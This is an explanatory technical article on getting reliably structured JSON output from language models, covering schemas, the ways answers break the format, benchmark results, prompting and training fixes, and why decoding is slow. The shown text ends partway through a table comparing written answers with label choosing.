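# Guaranteed structured output from language models: why generation is slow and unreliable, and how constrained decoding and classification heads help

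## What a program needs from a language model's answer

Structured output is text that a language model writes in a form another program can read, such as a record with named fields, a call to other software, or one label from a closed list. A person can read a chat reply in almost any layout, but software needs a predictable format. Code that adds up refunds will crash if it receives the words "about fifty dollars" instead of a number. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tools for structured output, traces the demand to uses such as data extraction and web navigation, where the output goes to a controller or a service without human review. According to the paper, ordinary generation doesn't guarantee the output's structure because it is probabilistic.

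A support desk makes a convenient test case. A customer writes: "Your app billed me twice for March. Please send back the extra $49.90 today, my rent is due tomorrow." Software has to route this ticket, and for that it needs three fields. The field `team` must hold one of billing, technical, account or sales. The field `urgent` is true or false, and `refund_amount` is a number, with 0 standing for "no refund requested". A good answer looks like this:

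```
{"team": "billing", "urgent": true, "refund_amount": 49.90}
```

### How a model writes that line

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every candidate a probability. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are one token each. Other text splits into more tokens per word, such as a 12-word German title in the textbook that becomes 27 tokens. Punctuation also uses tokens, which adds up in a format full of quotation marks and braces.

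For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Exponentiating gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5, so the probabilities are .44, .33, .15 and .08. Even the least likely word gets some probability. In the ticket example, the word "Sure" likewise has some probability of coming first, although the answer should start with a brace.

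Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling more like greedy decoding. The system divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it reaches .95.

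Low temperature suits a job like ticket routing, where variety has no value, but some models don't let programmers set it. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran 3,997 attempts at structured answers on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The GPT-5.6 family, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting, so they ran at their providers' defaults. Even greedy decoding only makes the answer repeatable, so if the most probable token is wrong, the answer is wrong every time.

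A forward pass is one run of the input through the network, and it produces logits for the next token. To write a whole answer, the system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for each new token. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* splits this work into two phases, prefill and decode, which it calls generation. In prefill, the network reads the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token. An article in ACM Queue explains that the length of this phase determines the wait for the first token. In decode, the network writes one token per forward pass, reusing the stored results instead of processing the earlier text again.

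The decode passes for one answer must run one after another, because each pass needs the token from the previous one. The ticket answer above is about twenty tokens long, so it takes about as many passes. Most of those tokens are punctuation and field names that the programmer knew in advance.

### JSON, grammars and schemas

The line above is JSON, the most common format for such answers. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard, defines a JSON value as a string, a number, true, false, null, an array (an ordered list of values) or an object. An object is a set of name/value pairs inside curly brackets. The values can be objects too, so records can nest to any depth.

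Bray defines all this with a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building each kind of piece out of smaller pieces. A text belongs to the format if the rules can build it, and otherwise it doesn't. Three of the rules cover most of what `refund_amount` needs:

```
number = [ minus ] int [ frac ] [ exp ]
int    = zero / ( digit1-9 *DIGIT )
frac   = decimal-point 1*DIGIT
```

Square brackets mark an optional part, a slash means "or", `*DIGIT` means any number of digits, and `1*DIGIT` means at least one. `49.90` is a valid number because `int` matches `49` and `frac` matches `.90`. `$49.90` fails because no rule for numbers allows a dollar sign. `049.90` also fails, because an integer part that starts with zero can't have any more digits. `"49.90"`, with quotation marks, is valid JSON, but it is a string rather than a number.

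This grammar admits every JSON document there is, and a given program wants only a few of them. A schema is a machine-readable description of those few: the fields, their types and their allowed values. The usual language for writing one is JSON Schema. The published specification, JSON Schema (2022), covers validation along with documentation and some other uses, and Geng and colleagues report that commercial providers such as OpenAI have built support for it directly into their interfaces. The schema for the ticket is short:

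```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "team": {"enum": ["billing", "technical", "account", "sales"]},
    "urgent": {"type": "boolean"},
    "refund_amount": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["team", "urgent", "refund_amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `enum` lists the only values the field may take, `required` makes all three fields compulsory, and the last line forbids any other fields. A negative refund would still pass, because ruling it out takes one more keyword. Schema authors often forget constraints like this.

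*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), an early working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats a schema as a grammar that defines a set of JSON documents. A validator tests whether a particular document is in that set. The draft allows validation keywords to accept or reject a document only on the basis of the schema and the document itself, so the support desk's validator can't check an answer against the customer's message.

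### Three bad answers and three demands

Here is an answer that a person would find helpful and a JSON parser (the code that turns JSON text into data) would reject at the first letter:

```
Sure! Here is the ticket in the format you asked for:
{"team": "billing", "urgent": true, "refund_amount": 49.90}
```

Code fences, the rows of backticks that chat models put around code so that it displays nicely, cause a similar problem. They were the most common failure in Verma's study, which put the schema in the prompt and then checked the output.

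The next answer parses without trouble:

```
{"team": "billing", "urgent": true, "refund_amount": "49.90"}
```

The amount is now a string, but the schema requires a number. In some programming languages, adding two such refunds joins the strings instead of summing the amounts. Pydantic, the Python library that Verma used for checking, would by default convert this string to a number without reporting an error, so whether the answer counts as a failure depends partly on how strict the checker is.

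The last one is the worst:

```
{"team": "technical", "urgent": true, "refund_amount": 49.90}
```

The answer is valid JSON and meets every rule of the schema, so no error message appears. But a customer with rent due tomorrow is now waiting in the engineers' queue, presumably because the model gave too much weight to the word "app".

So a program needs three things from an answer. The output must parse. It must be schema-valid, meaning that it parses and meets every rule of its schema. And it must have content accuracy, meaning that its content is right.

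Programs check these in order, and a failure at one stage can hide a failure at the next. Of 681 answers that had failed because of a code fence, Verma found that only 48.0% passed once the fence was removed. The others also broke some rule of the schema, usually a limit on the length of a field, and these violations did not appear in the parser's error messages.

An answer can be faithful in content and still break the schema. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to start with a letter. When asked for the identifier of an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which is a fair rendering of the name but failed validation. The schema is as much at fault as the model, because the prompt didn't indicate which valid spelling to use instead.

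In the measurements so far, models meet the schema far more often than they get every value right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and scored each value in the JSON they returned. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 met the schema 99.97% of the time, but scored only 0.486 on the share of answers with every field correct (an average that gives harder schemas more weight). GLM-4.7, the best model on single values, got 83.0% of them right.

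Some of that gap comes from strict marking, though strict marking alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. "United States" scores zero where the reference answer is "American", and by the benchmark's own estimate about 3% of the text records contain errors. The company behind the benchmark also has its own model in the ranking. The runs mostly had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and newer models may well do better.

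*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on a smaller and cleaner task, 300 restaurant orders with a hand-coded correct answer for each. The strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, produced schema-valid output every time and exactly the right order 83.0% of the time. Asking the provider to enforce the schema left accuracy about the same, at 81.3%. Another model, Qwen3-30B, was also schema-valid every time but right in under a third of cases. Given "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", it returned an integer quantity, as the schema required, but ordered both bowls with avocado.

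*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, uses the term "wrong-valid-schema rate" for the share of answers that are wrong but pass both the parser and the validator. It ranks this rate as the most important number for anyone running such a system. That seems right, because a program can detect a parse failure and ask again, but it can't detect that a valid answer has put a ticket in the wrong queue.

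### Open text and closed lists

The ticket's `team` and `urgent` fields together allow eight combinations, which the programmer can list in advance. Nobody can list every possible `refund_amount`, free-text summary, or list of disputed charges where each charge is an object with its own date and amount. Such open-ended output is common in practice, and 61% of the text schemas in Singh and colleagues' benchmark involve lists of objects or at least three levels of nesting. A model has to write these answers out. Constrained decoding, which rules out the tokens that would break the schema at every step, suits this task.

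A language model can choose among fixed labels without generating any text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". The program compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and picks the more likely one. This takes a single forward pass, can't produce a malformed answer, and gives a probability for the chosen label. Another method is to replace the model's last layer with a classification head, a small trained layer that outputs just a score for each label. Either method would work for `team` but not for `refund_amount`.

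Many systems generate every field because one request that returns one JSON object is simpler to program than two methods side by side. Whether that simplicity is worthwhile depends on how often plain generation breaks the required format and how long it takes, so anyone building the ticket router should start by measuring both. The next step is to enforce the schema during generation, and to check that the guarantee holds for real schemas and that the content doesn't get worse. After that, labels like `team` can move to methods that return them in one step.

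## Why unconstrained answers break the required format

The simplest way to get the ticket answer is to paste the schema into the prompt and ask for JSON only. With a strong model this works most of the time, but any request can still fail, because a schema in the prompt only makes valid tokens more likely without ruling out invalid ones.

### Every token keeps some probability

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. Tokens that would break the format therefore always have some chance of being sampled, and the sampler has no access to the schema, so it can't exclude them.

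Suppose the model has written the ticket answer as far as `"refund_amount":` and now gives a probability of 0.97 to a number and 0.02 to an opening quotation mark. Sampling will write a string instead of a number on about one such ticket in fifty, while greedy decoding will always write the number. But on another ticket the quotation mark might get 0.51, and then greedy decoding will write the string every time.

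Many samplers discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. This prevents some unlikely mistakes, but it can also discard a token the format requires, because the cut depends only on probability. If a model strongly favors opening with "Sure!", for example, the cut could remove the opening brace that a JSON object needs.

Training makes format errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. A model learns from a lot of well-formed JSON, and also from pages where people introduce JSON with a sentence or put it in a code fence. In a chat, an introductory sentence or a code fence is a reasonable prediction of what comes next.

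### Small error rates and long answers

If each token has probability $p$ of keeping the answer valid, and the tokens are independent, then an answer of $n$ tokens is valid with probability

$$P(\text{valid}) = p^n$$

If each token independently fits the required format with probability $p = 0.999$, a 200-token answer is valid with probability $p^{200} \approx 0.82$, so nearly one answer in five breaks the format. With $p = 0.9999$, the probability of a valid answer is about 0.98.

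| Chance that each token is fine | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98.0% | 81.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.99999 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The ticket answer is fairly unlikely to break the format because it is only about twenty tokens long, but many real answers are much longer. *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) introduces a dataset for training models to turn documents into JSON, with answers that average 997 tokens. Without any extra training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, met the schema on 91.15% of the test documents. By the formula, roughly one bad token in 11,000 is enough to make one document in eleven fail.

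### Why the same failures come back

Some tokens are more likely than others to break the format, and the formula doesn't account for this. Almost any token is valid inside a free-text summary. Most of the risk is at a few points, such as the first token of the answer, the first character of each value and any quotation mark inside a string.

Many failures are systematic, but the formula also assumes that each answer fails independently. Under that assumption, retrying would nearly solve the problem, because three tries would cut an 18% failure rate to 0.6%. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked models to solve arithmetic word problems and return a JSON object with the fields `reasoning` and `answer`. Gemma 2-9B put a code fence around the object on all 1,319 test problems, so none of its answers parsed, although 88.4% were mathematically correct. OpenAI's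 GPT-4o also added code fences, and none of its answers were valid, although 95.7% were correct.

These runs used temperature 0, so asking again would have produced the same fence. Sampling at a higher temperature may not help either. Chavan (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* that small models' format failures stayed the same across three temperatures. Programs that retry therefore usually add the validator's error message to the prompt, so the second attempt starts from different text.

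Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, measured how much answers vary when nothing in the prompt changes. They gave 75 prompts to six models, ten times each at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. They then compared the answers to each prompt as trees of fields and values, and turned the spread of the similarities into a score:

$$C = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 2\hat\sigma}\right)^{20}$$

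Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities divided by its largest possible value. The score is 1 when the similarities don't vary, but it falls quickly, to 0.67 at $\hat\sigma = 0.01$ and 0.15 at $\hat\sigma = 0.05$.

On structure alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.999 and Amazon's Nova Pro scored 0.728. Nova Pro's scores had a standard deviation of 0.430, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly all of them must have been close to 0 or 1. Nova Pro was steady in about three quarters of cases and erratic in the rest, a very different pattern from a small, constant risk of error at each token.

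These models are now old, and the score measures only consistency, so a model that made the same mistake ten times out of ten would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's content varied far more than its structure, with a gap of about 0.5 between the two scores.

### The ways an answer breaks

Models can break the required format by adding text to an answer. In Verma's study, Markdown code fences accounted for 681 of the 1,126 failures. Other answers opened with a sentence of prose, and some returned the schema itself instead of a filled-in record. These errors vary by model, and larger models don't always avoid them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) required answers inside a particular tag. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tag 46.9% of the time, and the Llama models used it every time.

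A model can give a value the wrong type, such as writing a refund as the string `"49.90"` instead of a number. Verma's study recorded no such errors, but its lenient validator would have accepted most of them.

**Missing or invented fields.** A model might leave out `urgent` because the customer never used the word, or add a `"reason"` field that the schema forbids. Verma's validator ignored extra fields but checked for missing ones, which were never the main error in any failure. Smaller models do worse. Ahn and colleagues measured the share of keys in each answer that were not in the schema, and found 5.6% for Qwen3-4B and 27.0% for Llama-3.2-3B.

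**Labels outside the list.** The `team` field allows only four values, so validation rejects both `"payments"`, a sensible name for the billing team, and `"Billing"`, which is wrongly capitalized. Verma found labels outside the list even though the prompt included the full schema.

Length caps are hard for a model to meet because it writes in tokens, while a schema counts characters. One of Verma's schemas capped a notes field at 250 characters and two others at 400. Raising the caps removed length violations for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To check that the looser caps were the cause, Verma validated the old answers against the new limits, and the same violations went away.

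**Bad escaping.** JSON marks the end of a string with a quotation mark, so a quotation mark inside the string needs a backslash in front of it. A ticket summary that quotes the customer will break if the model forgets one:

```
{"summary": "Customer writes "billed me twice" and wants a refund"}
```

Backslashes in JSON strings need escaping too, and LaTeX, the usual notation for mathematical formulas, is full of them. A square root in LaTeX is `\sqrt`, which a JSON parser rejects because `\s` is not a valid escape. When Galeone and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B for LaTeX answers inside JSON, 47.4% of the outputs were valid.

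Some unescaped LaTeX commands corrupt the string without causing a parse error. The paper gives `\times` as an example of an invalid escape, but `\t` is JSON's escape for a tab, so a standard parser would accept the string and return a tab followed by "imes". Qwen 2.5-7B made the opposite mistake in two of five runs on harder problems, escaping its backslashes twice.

**Truncation.** Every request has a limit on the number of tokens in the answer. Singh and colleagues set it at 2,048, and Verma used 4,096 for the Anthropic models. If the model reaches the limit in the middle of an object, the closing braces never arrive and the whole answer fails to parse:

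```
{"team": "billing", "urgent": true, "refund_am
```

Long lists can be cut off at the output limit, and so can answers from models that write out their reasoning first, if the reasoning counts toward the limit. Such cutoffs may explain why a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B failed to produce parseable JSON on 70.4% of Ahn and colleagues' documents, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary version.

### How often it happens

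Function calling is a common and demanding case of structured output, in which the model names a piece of software to run and fills in its arguments as JSON. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested four Llama models on the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, with and without its constrained decoding engine enforcing the format. With enforcement, the arguments always met the schema.

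| Model | Schema-valid, unconstrained | Correct calls, unconstrained | Correct calls, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% |

The 70B model (70 billion parameters) broke the schema more often than the 8B model, but it was the most accurate of the four models once the engine enforced the format. Its low score without enforcement was therefore mostly due to formatting errors. Without enforcement, about 88% of its schema-valid calls were correct, assuming every correct call was also valid. With enforcement, 86% of all its calls were correct, so it must have chosen the right function and arguments in most of the calls it had formatted incorrectly. Enforcement made all of the 1B model's calls valid, but two thirds of them were still wrong.

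Li and colleagues were testing their own engine, and these Llama models date from 2024. The problem is much smaller for frontier models. Singh and colleagues put the schema in the prompt and left the provider's enforcement off. Their text records come from encyclopedia passages, while the scanned documents and meetings reached the models as transcripts. The share of schema-valid answers, with harder schemas weighted more heavily, was:

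| Model | Text (5,000 records) | Scanned documents (209) | Meetings (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 74.6% | 53.9% |

On text, the median rate of usable answers across the 21 models was 97.5%. At that rate, a support desk with 10,000 tickets a day would get 250 unusable answers daily. Of 5,000 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 659 didn't parse.

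Every model in the table did worse on the other two sources. The meeting transcripts are long, averaging 7,373 tokens, but length doesn't explain the lower scores on scanned documents, which are shorter than the text records. The scanned documents do have harder schemas, with 88% rated hard in the benchmark's own grading, compared with 61% for text. Each figure is rough because there are so few records, but a score on clean text is clearly a poor guide to performance on messier sources.

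Newer models probably follow the required format better, though models from the same company still differ widely. Verma's August 2026 tests used a three-step job, with a separate schema for each step, and retried any step that failed, so a perfect run takes three attempts. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

*Lot Machine* (2026), a study of extracting records from auction catalogs, found that large hosted models worked reasonably well when the prompt included a schema. The local models it tested, which run on an organization's own hardware and were compressed to fit smaller machines, produced no valid JSON with the same kind of prompt.

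### Better prompts

Many of these failures are habits, so a prompt that targets the habit can fix a lot of them. Galeone and colleagues' first prompt, the kind a programmer would write before seeing any output, asked for a JSON object with two named fields. On the arithmetic problems, 74.3% of Qwen 2.5-7B's answers were both correct and valid, compared with 44.4% for Llama 3.1-8B and none for Gemma 2-9B and GPT-4o.

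They then used AloLab, a tool developed at their company, Alomana, to improve the prompt automatically. It runs the target model on sample problems, checks each answer, and passes the results to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looks for patterns in the failures and rewrites the prompt. After four rounds, it keeps the prompt that did best on separate validation problems. For Gemma, the main change was adding blunt rules against code fences and extra text, and this one revision raised its score on the validation problems from zero to about 80%.

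In the final test, all three small models scored between 84% and 87%, and GPT-4o reached 95.2%. Llama had trouble with LaTeX, so the rewritten prompt asked for plain text such as `sqrt(5)` instead, and valid outputs rose from 47.4% to 77.9%. That seems the better fix, since the model no longer has to write backslashes correctly.

The method has limits. Testing five runs on one model and dataset took 5,000 to 10,000 model calls. When a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, rewrote the prompts, Llama's average fell to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. One Qwen run broke its own JSON in the second round and never recovered. Fixing one problem can also expose another. When Verma tried prompts that discouraged fences, length violations became more common, probably because the fences had been hiding them.

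Galeone and colleagues also report that their prompts beat constrained decoding, which scored between 15% and 52% when used alone and took at least 3.6 times as long. This is weak evidence against constrained decoding, because neither constrained setup had a prompt that described the format the grammar enforced. More than half of Gemma's constrained answers were exact duplicates. The slowdown is also far larger than the 9% that Ahn and colleagues measured with a newer engine.

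*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models with five prompting strategies and concluded that the strategy matters more than the size of the model. But Verma points out that four of the five strategies also switched on format enforcement in the software serving the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. The strategies made the structure of smaller models' answers more reliable, but the content had more errors.

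### Training on schemas

Another approach is to change the model through training, but the training data is hard to make. Each example needs a document, a schema and a JSON answer known to be correct, and if a language model writes the answers, its mistakes end up in the data. Ahn and colleagues start from spreadsheets. A model writes a report around each table and proposes a schema and a JSON answer, and a program checks every value in the answer against the table and discards examples that fail.

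They trained four small models on 18,560 of these examples and tested them on 851 others. Schema compliance rose from 91.2% to 98.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 21.6% to 93.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen3-4B also got the whole record exactly right 74.3% of the time, up from 38.0%. But it still broke the schema on about 15 of the 851 documents after training, because training makes invalid tokens less likely without preventing the sampler from picking them.

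Training Qwen3-4B with the same recipe on three other structured-output datasets lowered its schema compliance by 6.8, 16.2 and 47.9 points. Some of the gain from the new data must come from similarity between its training and test sets. On an outside benchmark with deeply nested schemas, the trained Llama-3.2-1B scored only 38.0% on format, up from 2.3% before training.

Ahn and colleagues also compared training against grammar constraints, which they applied with XGrammar, the predecessor of Li and colleagues' engine. XGrammar could compile 798 of the 851 schemas. On those, it raised the untrained model's schema compliance by 3.1 points but lowered exact matches by 4.1 points and the share of correct values by 2.2. Training raised all three measures, by 7.1, 36.2 and 21.9 points respectively. Constraints increased the median response time by about 9%, while the trained model ran slightly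 faster than the untrained one.

The comparison favors training partly because the test rewards putting the right values in the right fields, which a token mask can't ensure. Oddly, though, constraints didn't bring compliance close to 100% on schemas the engine had accepted. Training also requires GPUs and access to the model's weights, and a team using a hosted model may have neither.

Training also helped on real documents, especially long ones. On political-advertising invoices of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the untrained Qwen3-4B met the schema 84.8% of the time, and the trained version always did. On a mixed set of forms and public records, the trained model's lead grew from 2.5 points on the shortest documents to 53.8 points on those between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Beyond that length, both versions failed on most documents.

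## Why generated answers are slow

A model that never broke the format would still take a noticeable time to write its answer. The wait has two parts, prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer). *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a study of sending AI jobs over WiFi, combines them in a short formula:

$$T \approx T_{\text{prefill}} + n \times t_{\text{token}}$$

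Here $n$ is the number of output tokens and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the time for one decode step.

The three-field ticket answer is only about twenty tokens long, but a real support desk would probably want more fields. With a language, a product and a customer plan added, the answer looks like this:

```
{"team": "billing", "urgent": true, "refund_amount": 49.90,
 "language": "en", "product": "app", "plan": "family"}
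```

The answer is about 40 tokens long. At 25 ms per token, roughly the speed of a mid-sized model on a good consumer graphics card, the model takes about a second to write it. Only about eight of the tokens carry values such as `billing` or `49.90`. The model spends the other 0.8 seconds writing braces, quotation marks, commas and field names, nearly all of which the schema already determines.

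A person reading a chat reply can start at the first word, but a program usually can't act on half a JSON object, so it has to wait for the closing brace.

The timings in Geng and colleagues' benchmark fit the formula well. Llama-3.1-8B, running alone on one GPU (the chip that does the model's arithmetic), took 0.10 seconds to produce its first token and 15.4 ms for each later token. Its unconstrained answers to function-calling schemas were about 65 tokens long, so the formula predicts 1.09 seconds, and the measured median was 1.08 seconds.

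The fixed share of an answer isn't always as large as in the ticket. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) counts the tokens in one JSON answer where the model chose 27 and the schema forced seven. Long names and free text lower the share, and so do optional fields, because the model has to decide whether to include them.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

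Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, while decode is "inherently sequential" (Ma and Patterson, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026).

Language models write much more slowly than they read. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, timed Qwen2.5-32B on Nvidia's A100, an older data-center GPU. The model read a 64-token prompt in 46 ms, then took about 45 ms to write each token. It read a 4,096-token prompt in 1.24 seconds, but writing that many tokens would take about three minutes.

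Adding GPUs speeds up reading the prompt but not writing the answer. With two GPUs, the time to read the long prompt fell from 1.24 to 0.66 seconds. The time to write each token rose from 45 to 49 ms with two GPUs and to 54 ms with four, because the GPUs had to exchange results for every token and each had little to compute in between.

Prefill can still take most of the time when the prompt is long and the answer is short. With 4,096 input tokens and 16 output tokens, it took nearly two thirds of the total time on a single GPU. A ticket with a long email thread attached could have a similarly long prompt and short answer. Servers can shorten prefill by storing the results for text that every request repeats, such as the instructions and the schema, since prefill time depends on the number of tokens the server hasn't stored.

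### Why each step takes so long

To write one token, the GPU has to move all the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units. It uses them for a single token and then has to load them again for the next one. This puts a floor under the time per token:

$$t_{\text{token}} \gtrsim \frac{\text{size of the weights in bytes}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Human-Less LLM Serving* for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 14 GB. An A100 can move 2,039 GB per second, so each token takes at least 7 ms, which limits the speed to about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens per second, so they are idle for most of each step. The same calculation for a 32B model gives 31 ms, not far below the 45 ms that Wang and colleagues measured on the A100.

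In prefill, the processor loads the weights once for all the tokens in the prompt. This is also why reading 64 tokens took as long as writing one. *SPAD* (2025), a hardware design study, found that memory also limits how fast very short prompts are read.

Newer chips have helped less than their gains in arithmetic speed suggest. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

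Speculative decoding partly gets around the limit of one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the main model can check them all in one pass because the draft supplies an input for every position. This works less well on JSON, because the small model drafts without reference to the schema and often gets the punctuation or indentation wrong. Zhang and Arora (2026), in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, measured only 1.3 to 2.1 tokens per pass with three such drafting methods. When the grammar filled in the tokens it had already determined, this rose to between 3.6 and 5.4, and single requests finished 2.7 to 2.8 times sooner.

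The test suited the method because every answer had the same eleven keys and the same layout. It didn't measure whether the answers were still correct. Filling in forced text can change how the text splits into tokens, and when it did, the model sometimes chose different values.

Guidance, one of the constrained decoding tools that Geng and colleagues tested, also skips ahead through forced text. It skipped about 16 of 42 tokens and finished in 0.50 seconds, compared with 1.08 for the unconstrained model. Two other tools took longer than the unconstrained model, partly because they spend time computing token masks.

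Diffusion models produce all the tokens at once and then refine them over several passes, but most language models generate tokens one at a time.

### Sharing the GPU with other users

Loading the weights is the slow part, so a server can use batching, which means loading them once and writing one token for each of many requests. According to Lian and colleagues, a single request uses 5–10% of a GPU's capacity, and a batch of 64 can use 80–90%.

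Each extra request still adds some work of its own. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), a study of how providers could charge for speed, models the time per token as

$$t_{\text{token}} = d + eB + fBx$$

where $d$ is the time to load the weights, $B$ is the number of requests in the batch and $x$ is the prompt length. The constants $e$ and $f$ cover scheduling and reading each request's stored results. Suppose $d$ is 20 ms and each request adds 0.5 ms. A lone user waits 20.5 ms per token, and the server writes 49 tokens per second. With 64 users, each waits 52 ms, and the server writes about 1,230 tokens per second. The provider gets 25 times the output from the same chip, but the 40-token ticket answer now takes 2.1 seconds instead of 0.8.

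In tests of three models, Wang and colleagues found that throughput leveled off as batches grew, while the wait per token kept getting longer. The provider of a hosted model chooses the batch size, so the same request may take a customer longer at a busy hour.

Providers also accept lower throughput so that the first word arrives quickly. On prompts of 64,000 tokens, Lian and colleagues found that the strictest limit on time to first token cut a server's output from 5,130 to 2,050 tokens per second. A more typical limit reduced output by 20% when programs sent requests back to back, but by only 1.9% when requests arrived at a human pace. A ticket router doesn't benefit from a fast first token, so a setting that favors finishing the whole answer would suit it better.

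### Reasoning, retries and slow requests

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of reasoning takes a decode step. At 25 ms per token, 500 tokens of reasoning would delay the opening brace of the ticket by 12.5 seconds. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that reasoning made office-style tasks take four to six times as long. Reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 58.7% to 69.1%, but the model wrote eleven times as many tokens.

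The gain can be much smaller when the answer is just a label. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested reasoning on a classification task with records from two US states. In Florida, reasoning added 1.0 points of accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash and 3.4 for a small Qwen model, and in North Carolina the results were inconsistent. With reasoning, Gemini took about 2.8 times as long and the Qwen models about five times as long. For a field like `team`, such a small gain doesn't seem worth the extra time.

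A retry takes the full time given by the formula again, usually with a longer prompt. If 2.5% of answers fail, the median rate in Singh and colleagues' text test, the average wait barely changes, but one request in forty takes at least twice as long.

Averages hide delays like these, so engineers usually report the median latency, which half of requests stay within, and the P95 latency, which 95% stay within. The gap between the two can be wide because answer length varies, even for the same prompt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chats. For a typical prompt, the 90th-percentile answer length was 4.6 times the median, and the 99th-percentile length was 10.8 times the median.

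The paper explains this by the chance of stopping at each token. If that chance were the same in every run, very long answers would be rare. But some runs wander into text where stopping is unlikely, and these can go on for a long time. When the stopping chance varies between runs in this way, the probability of an answer longer than $n$ tokens falls only as a power of $n$:

$$P(L > n) \sim \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

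where $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants.

Those were chat replies, and a JSON answer made only of short labels varies much less. Adding free-text summaries, open-ended lists or reasoning text makes it vary more again. The token limit then sets the worst case. At 25 ms per token, a model that reaches a 2,048-token limit takes about 51 seconds. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out that even a slight slowdown on every token adds up over a long answer.

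### Writing compared with choosing

If a model spends most of its time generating text the schema has already fixed, a program could skip the writing and have the model only choose among the allowed values. In September 2026, Mark Bartlett compared the two approaches on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 3090, in InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090*. He used Qwen3.6-27B, compressed to fit the card, to sort 47 messages to a software agent by filling in three fields, `tool`, `mode` and `scope`, each with four possible labels.

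Bartlett had the model write the answer in four layouts of different lengths. To have it choose from the allowed labels instead, he used a modified version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. This version scores all the allowed labels in one batch and takes the best one for each field.

| Method | Tokens written | Mean time | P95 | Time relative to choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
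| Write the bare values | 4.5 | 0.392 s | 0.475 s | 1.32× |
| Write compact JSON | 19.7 | 0.782 s | 0.908 s | 2.63× |
| Write indented JSON | 28.1 | 0.997 s | 1.050 s | 3.35× |
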